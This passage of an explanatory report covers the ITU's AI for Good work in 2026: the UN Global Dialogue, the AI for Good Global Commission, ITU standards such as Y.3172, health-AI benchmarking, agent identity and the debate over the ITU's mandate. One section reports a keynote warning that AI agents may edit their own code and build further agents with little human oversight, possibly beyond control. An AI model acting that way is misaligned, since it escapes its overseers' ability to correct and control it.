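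Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. That is reasonable, but it leaves governments to decide what to do, and the Panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in *Tech Policy Press* that the preliminary report did not establish the Panel's independence.

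### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, the summit's venue. Its co-chairs were El Salvador's UN ambassador, Egriselda López, and Estonia's, Rein Tammsaar. Four UN bodies supplied the secretariat, which the ITU and UNESCO coordinated, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

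The UN promised every government an equal seat, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. About 30 member states did not send a delegation. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers.

During six months of consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions. Most other groups, including companies, academics and civil society, put safety first. Governments probably differed because most of them represent countries with little AI industry and worry more about being left behind than about what a leading laboratory might build. The two aims are compatible in principle, but they compete for the same money and two days of discussion.

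The great powers also differed. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about economic growth, liberty and adopting AI. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further than either, calling for controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge on child safety and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. China was building its own forum. Later that month in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, with no Western members and few African ones.

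The Dialogue's main product was a summary by its co-chairs. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI has great promise for development, but countries have to weigh its risks and build real capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
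- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

These points are close to the ten from 2025, though they put more weight on children. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested a worldwide roadmap for governing AI that would take countries "from fragmentation to execution", which is far more ambitious than four areas of convergence.

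Policy experts at a private meeting summarized by Tanner and colleagues had mixed opinions of the result. Several were optimistic, and more than one thought this was the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. One said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, which seems about right because the UN has no power to make them take part.

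The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Its current mandate covers no sessions after that, so its future is undecided, although the Panel has a three-year term. More than 500 of the 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva meeting included requests to continue the process.

### What was left for the ITU

The ITU seems not to have held a governance day in 2026. Its closing release attributes the week's governance talks to the UN Dialogue and mentions no separate event, and its *From principles to practice* (2026) presents the summit as the practical sequel to the Dialogue. Two rival governance meetings in one week would have made little sense. The Dialogue, a General Assembly forum, has a mandate from governments that the ITU's governance day never had, but its thematic sessions used panels and remarks from people who had signed up in advance, which leaves less room for argument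 than a discussion among ten people at a table.

The ITU still has a coordinating role inside the UN, where it has led the inter-agency working group on AI with UNESCO since 2021. In May 2024, the group published a white paper on which existing UN institutions and rules could apply to AI, and the heads of the UN's organizations endorsed it. UNESCO contributes a recommendation on AI ethics that 194 countries have agreed to and a method for assessing a country's readiness, which about 50 countries had used by 2024. The ITU contributes technical standards and publishes the yearly tally of UN AI projects. The tally can help an agency find out who is already working on a problem, but it doesn't oblige anyone to merge overlapping projects.

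### The Global Commission

On 2 July 2026, four days before the Dialogue opened, Paul Kagame, Marc Benioff and Bogdan-Martin launched another ITU body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its members, about 44 in all, include heads of state and government, the heads of UN agencies, and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) described it as an attempt to connect the people building advanced AI with politicians from around the world.

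The Commission has no evident power to bind governments or companies. It is modeled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU runs with UNESCO. That commission has spent more than 15 years tracking internet access, influencing policy and attracting investment. The ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* said the new body would "complement" the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

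One objection to the Commission is that it will duplicate the work of the Panel, which already gathers evidence, and the Dialogue, which already brings governments and companies together to discuss trust and access. But the overlap may be greatest with the ITU's older work. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the Commission gave priority to the divide facing the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, which is also the Broadband Commission's subject.

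The other objection is that the Commission favours industry. Every government can attend the Dialogue, whereas only a few sit on the Commission, alongside the companies they may need to regulate. The civil society groups that wrote to Bogdan-Martin that week had good reason to complain about their absence. The best defence is that chief executives can commit money, computing power and engineers, which neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can do. The Commission will be worth having if its members make such commitments and the ITU publishes whether they keep them, but not if it mostly issues calls for urgent action, since the UN already has enough of those.

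### How Bogdan-Martin's message changed

At the 2023 summit, Bogdan-Martin called for "guardrails to ensure AI is safe, responsible and inclusive". A year later, on AI Governance Day, she said AI's risks, more than its benefits, "keep us all awake at night". She also said it was risky for a few hands to hold so much power over AI. She said governments could start making rules before they fully understood the technology, as they had with the internet. She named three essentials: technical standards, UN values such as human rights, and training for countries that lack skills.

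Her keynote on 8 July 2026 was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf with growing independence. In *Together for AI for Good* (Bogdan-Martin, 2026), she said agents may soon edit their own code and build further agents with little human oversight. She added that some people warn the next AI system could be "the last one we are ever able to control". She did not endorse the warning, but it is striking that the head of the ITU raised it at an event created to promote AI.

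She gave a more familiar answer, telling the audience "Not to fear AI. But to shape it" and saying that technology has agency only if people decide to give it some. That is hard to reconcile with her example of agents that build other agents, where a person may no longer be making that decision. She again proposed skills and standards as remedies, and member states re-elected her in November, giving her another four years to pursue them.

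The new element was verifying the identity of AI agents. She said agents already buy, sell and act for people but have no passports or phone numbers, and that the ITU was bringing experts together, partly through a new working group, to write standards for verifying who they are. Verification would let a bank know whose agent it is dealing with and help investigators trace a harmful transaction. The bank still wouldn't know whether the agent will do what its owner wants, which is closer to the problem Russell raised in 2024.

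## How the ITU's working groups turn AI topics into technical standards

Bogdan-Martin's plan to verify the identity of AI agents has gone to a focus group, where the ITU usually starts work on subjects too new for a technical standard.

A topic raised at the summit enters the standards process only when one of ITU-T's study groups, the permanent committees that write Recommendations, takes it up. The study group can then set up a focus group to collect examples, compare existing standards and draft specifications. Anyone from an ITU member state can join the focus group, whether or not their employer is a member, so doctors and road-safety experts can work alongside telecoms engineers. The focus group passes its drafts to the study group, whose members can use them, rewrite them or drop them.

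| Stage | Who may take part | What comes out | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit discussion | Anyone attending | An idea and people willing to work on it | Days |
| Focus group | Anyone from an ITU member state | Reports and draft specifications | About two to five years |
| Study group | Governments, and companies, universities and others that are ITU members | A draft Recommendation | Months to years |
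| Approval | The same members, or governments alone if the text could affect regulation | A Recommendation | Four weeks to several months |

Most purely technical texts take the quicker route to approval. Once a study group agrees on a draft, members get four weeks to comment, and the draft becomes a Recommendation if nobody objects. If members comment, either the editors revise the text and members get another three weeks to comment, or the text goes back to the study group. Texts that could affect regulation take longer. Governments get at least three months to consider them, and a single government can block approval at the study group's meeting.

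The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly meets every four years to set ITU-T's topics. At its October 2024 meeting in New Delhi, several regional blocs wanted to change ITU-T's rules of procedure. According to the Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), the main concern was a proposal to let regional branches of study groups write regional Recommendations. Regional Recommendations might suit local conditions better, but they could also let a few governments put the ITU's name on a contested technology without persuading the rest of the world. The assembly kept the rules unchanged and postponed any revision until 2028.

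Recommendations are voluntary because they need only the agreement of a committee, and few governments would let a committee that includes foreign companies make law for them. The ITU's binding rules, such as the Radio Regulations, are treaties that governments negotiate and accept for themselves. Even so, an operator can write a Recommendation into a purchasing contract, and a government without its own experts may copy it into regulation.

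### From the 2017 summit to a standard for 5G

The clearest example of the whole process began with discussions at the first summit, in June 2017. That November, Study Group 13, which covers future networks, set up a focus group on machine learning for 5G. Mobile networks constantly produce measurements, and a model trained on them can predict congestion or faults. But each supplier built these tools differently, so an operator couldn't easily move a model from one supplier's network to another's.

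The group's answer was a common architecture, which the ITU approved as Recommendation Y.3172 in June 2019, two years after the summit. At its centre is a "pipeline" of seven parts. Suppose an operator wants to predict which phone masts will be overloaded in the next hour:

- The source is the equipment that produces the data, such as the masts themselves.
- The collector gathers the data.
- The preprocessor cleans them and puts them in a form the model can use.
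- The model predicts the load on each mast.
- The policy part applies the operator's rules to the prediction, for example by forbidding any change that could interrupt emergency calls.
- The distributor sends the resulting instruction to the right places.
- The sink is the equipment that acts on it, perhaps by moving some users to a neighbouring mast.

The operator describes what it wants in an "intent", and a component called the orchestrator uses this to choose the parts, place them in the network and connect them. The orchestrator also monitors the model and can have it retrained or replaced if it performs badly. A separate sandbox lets engineers train and test models on simulated or copied data before using them in the live network.

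Separating the model from the policy is sensible because the operator can firmly limit what the system does even when nobody can fully explain a prediction. However, Y.3172 is a framework and doesn't specify which model to use or how accurate it must be. It also doesn't define every message between the parts, so two products could both follow Y.3172 and still not work together.

The focus group closed in July 2020. Its other work led to Y.3173, a method for grading how autonomous a network is, and Y.3176, which covers connecting networks to marketplaces for models. A later group on autonomous networks contributed Y.3181, which develops the sandbox.

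There is little evidence that operators use Y.3172 in live networks. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists a toolkit for adding machine learning to 5G and competitions in which students and professionals build models for networks. These make the architecture easier to try, but they aren't deployments. 3GPP, the industry partnership that writes the main 5G specifications, has also defined its own function for network analytics, which operators can use instead. Nobody has to tell the ITU when they adopt a Recommendation, so some use may go unrecorded.

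### Testing medical software on hidden data

The 2018 summit led to a more ambitious group, a focus group on AI for health, which the ITU and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up that July. Thomas Wiegand, a German engineer, led it, and Stephen Ibaraki, one of the summit's founders, was vice-chair.

A company can report that its software detects a disease with 95 percent accuracy, but if it chose the test images itself, the figure may be a poor guide to how the software will perform in a hospital. The model may even have seen some of those images in training. The group's organizers outlined a remedy in *The Lancet* in 2019. Specialists in each field would assemble test cases with known diagnoses and keep them secret. Developers would submit their software, and independent evaluators would run every product on the same cases and score the results.

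Keeping the test cases secret stops developers from training on the answers, but the cases also have to resemble the patients doctors will see, which may require data from many countries. Somebody has to get permission to use those data, pay clinicians to label them, and replace cases that become outdated or leak. A score can also go out of date when the developer updates the software.

The group worked on these problems in eye disease, malaria, dentistry, radiology, symptom checkers and other areas. It produced testing code and documents on ethics, regulation, data quality, training, evaluation and adoption. WHO was to approve the health guidance and the ITU the technical specifications. A health ministry writing its first rules for medical AI could save a lot of time by starting from this material.

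The benchmark fell short of the original plan, and the group left no permanent international testing service whose scores a hospital could check before buying a product. The group was set up for two years and lasted five, until the Global Initiative on AI for Health took over its work in July 2023. According to the ITU, the new body aims to promote standardized guidelines, encourage work across sectors and bring in more participants. These aims are easier to achieve than running hidden tests, but less useful to a doctor choosing between two products.

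### The other focus groups

The driving group, formed after the 2019 summit, prepared reports on monitoring automated vehicles after their approval, so that regulators could judge them by how they drive on the road. The ITU now works on the subject through an initiative on AI for road safety.

A group on natural disasters, run with the UN's weather and environment agencies, studied how AI could improve data, forecasting and warnings. Its successor is the Global Initiative on Resilience to Natural Hazards. In related work, the ITU has used AI to map places that mobile phone alerts can't reach, and has results for 33 countries. The farming group, a partnership with the Food and Agriculture Organization, studied uses of AI and connected sensors in agriculture and the standards they would need.

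The group on environmental efficiency wrote reports on the energy and resources that AI and other new technologies consume. Study Group 5, the ITU's environment committee, has since published guidelines for assessing an AI system's environmental impact. The group on AI-native networks, which have AI built in from the start, supports Study Group 13. Study Group 13 is also developing a benchmark for generative AI in telecoms. A newer group covers embodied AI, such as robots.

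The telecoms groups have the best record of turning drafts into Recommendations, probably because many of the members who approve the text also build or run networks. Hospitals and farmers have no comparable presence in the study groups. The ITU's headline total of more than 470 AI standards doesn't show this difference, because it counts "related publications" and work still in development along with finished Recommendations.

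### Deepfakes, a shared database and AI agents

Much of the current work involves the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. The ITU, ISO and IEC lead a collaboration on marking and detecting synthetic media. The collaboration released two papers in July 2025, one on technical standards and one on policy.

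There are three main ways to tell whether a picture or recording is real. A watermark is a hidden signal that the generating software adds to its output. A provenance record is a signed history of where a file came from and who edited it. A detector looks for traces of AI in a file that has neither. Standards help most with the first two, since a news site can read a mark or record only if its software supports the format. They help less against a determined forger, who can use software that adds no watermark or strip the record from the file, so a missing mark doesn't show whether a file is real. Detectors also make mistakes.

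The AI standards database, launched at the same summit, lists more than 800 standards and publications from the ITU, ISO, the IEC and other bodies. A company can use it to find which standards apply to its product, and a committee can check whether another committee has already done the same work. ITU, ISO and IEC members also hold a yearly AI standards summit. The second, in December 2025, adopted a "Seoul Statement" on developing international AI standards.

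According to the ITU, the focus group on agentic AI, announced in July 2026, is to develop frameworks for trusted digital identity and find ways to keep agents' behaviour trustworthy and accountable throughout their lifecycle. The identity work is close to what telecoms engineers already do with phone numbers and certificates. An agent could present a credential showing who operates it and what it may do.

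Accountability is harder to standardize. A standard can specify what information an AI agent must log, but legislators and courts have to decide whether the owner, the developer or the company that deployed it should pay when it causes harm.

The new group will also have to coordinate with existing committees. Study Group 17, which leads on security, is already writing standards on threats from AI agents, trust frameworks and identity management, while Study Group 13 works on how agents communicate and collaborate. According to the Internet Society, members in New Delhi had already told study groups, including these two, to coordinate their work on "trust" and "trustworthiness". Without that coordination, the ITU could end up with competing definitions of a trustworthy agent.

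### The Antalya AI Pledge

On 16 November 2026, the ITU and Türkiye's presidency of COP31, that year's UN climate conference, launched a pledge on AI's climate footprint. Governments, companies, research institutions and civil society groups can sign it. According to the ITU (2026), the pledge has four parts: cleaner power and more efficient infrastructure for AI, responsible design and purchasing, better reporting of environmental impacts, and support for climate uses of AI in poorer countries.

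The ITU's guidelines for measuring an AI system's environmental footprint give signatories a common method. Without one, a company can make its AI look cleaner by counting only the electricity a model uses to answer questions, leaving out its training, the manufacture of chips or the water that cools the data centre. The ITU says signatories commit to "measurable actions", but the four parts it published contain no common target for emissions, energy or water, so a signatory could improve its reporting while its total consumption rises.

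Organizers plan to track progress at the climate conferences every year until 2030. The pledge doesn't depend on the main negotiations, which broke down in Antalya on 22 November without a final agreement, according to a report linked in Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026).

### Chinese companies and facial recognition

In December 2019 the *Financial Times*, using leaked documents, reported that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. The drafts went beyond technical details such as image formats and described uses for the technology, including police checks on people in public places, attendance checks at work and matching faces against blacklists.

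Critics said this went beyond technical specification into policy recommendation. They also pointed out that few human rights or data protection experts attend ITU standards meetings, and that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. China was selling surveillance equipment to many of these countries, so a company could help write a standard in Geneva and then offer them a product that already met it.

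The companies were entitled to make proposals, and European and American firms also try to get their technology into standards. A common specification can make it easier for buyers to change suppliers. Recommendations are voluntary, but that is a weak safeguard because the people whose faces the cameras scan have no say in whether their government adopts them. A technical standard shouldn't list recommended police uses unless people who understand the legal and human consequences have helped write it.

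### How far the ITU's mandate goes

In *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, ITU member states told the agency to act on AI "within its mandate and core competencies". The ITU may study AI related to telecommunications, use AI to make networks more efficient and encourage the networks and services that AI needs. The resolution also backs AI for Good by name, as a way of working with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development. It does not instruct the ITU to regulate AI or write general rules on ethics, and it acknowledges that UNESCO, the OECD and a joint committee of ISO and the IEC already work on AI.

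TelecomTV's *ITU lays ‘solid foundation for our digital future’ at WTSA-24* (2024) described a call, made before the New Delhi assembly, to reinforce the ITU's remit over standards for "ethical" AI. The result, the ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), was more modest. In it, members told study groups to continue applying AI to telecommunications, in areas such as operations, energy, reliability and security, and to keep existing AI Recommendations up to date. The preamble mentions trustworthiness, but the instructions do not.

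Some governments want safety to have a more prominent place. China led a common Asia-Pacific proposal, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran, for a resolution on standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecommunications, according to *New Res (AI)*, a page from APT, the region's intergovernmental telecoms body. The case for a wider ITU role is that nearly every government belongs to the ITU, whereas the OECD's members are mainly rich countries. AI is also becoming part of the network itself, so engineers who write standards for an agent's identity can hardly ignore what the agent is allowed to do.

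The case for a narrow role is that the ITU's expertise is in communications and that other bodies already cover AI more generally. Duplicate standards cost companies money and let them choose the least demanding one. Some people also distrust an organization in which governments make the final decisions. CircleID reported that the Internet Society made a similar argument before the Doha conference, when it opposed moving parts of internet architecture and identifier management to the ITU from the bodies that already handle them. The focus groups' record supports a fairly narrow role in standards, since the ITU has done best where its own members would use the result. That role could still include work on the identity of AI agents.

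The United States sought to narrow the mandate further by rewriting Resolution 214 at Doha, Anthony Rutkowski wrote in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. The American proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and barred ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The United States, Canada and European governments had helped to draft the original resolution in 2022. Rutkowski called the other five proposals "modest". They came from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and a group of China, India and Vietnam.

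The name change would have been odd for an agency whose AI standards cover topics such as predicting network traffic and compressing images. The ban would have had larger effects. The ITU helps run the secretariats of the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, trains officials in AI governance and supports countries writing national AI strategies. A strict reading of the ban could have ended this work, including help that developing countries had asked for.

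The published outcome looks closer to the ITU's existing mandate. According to Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, delegates agreed to promote "secure and interoperable" uses of AI, support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient communications, and help developing countries build skills. Arete News described the outcome as an expansion of the ITU's AI work. The amount of work may grow, but the stated purpose of the standards is still better communications, and the summary doesn't mention governance, regulation or ethics. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's legal texts. The ITU restricts the provisional version to authorized users, so outsiders can't yet check whether any of the American restrictions remain.
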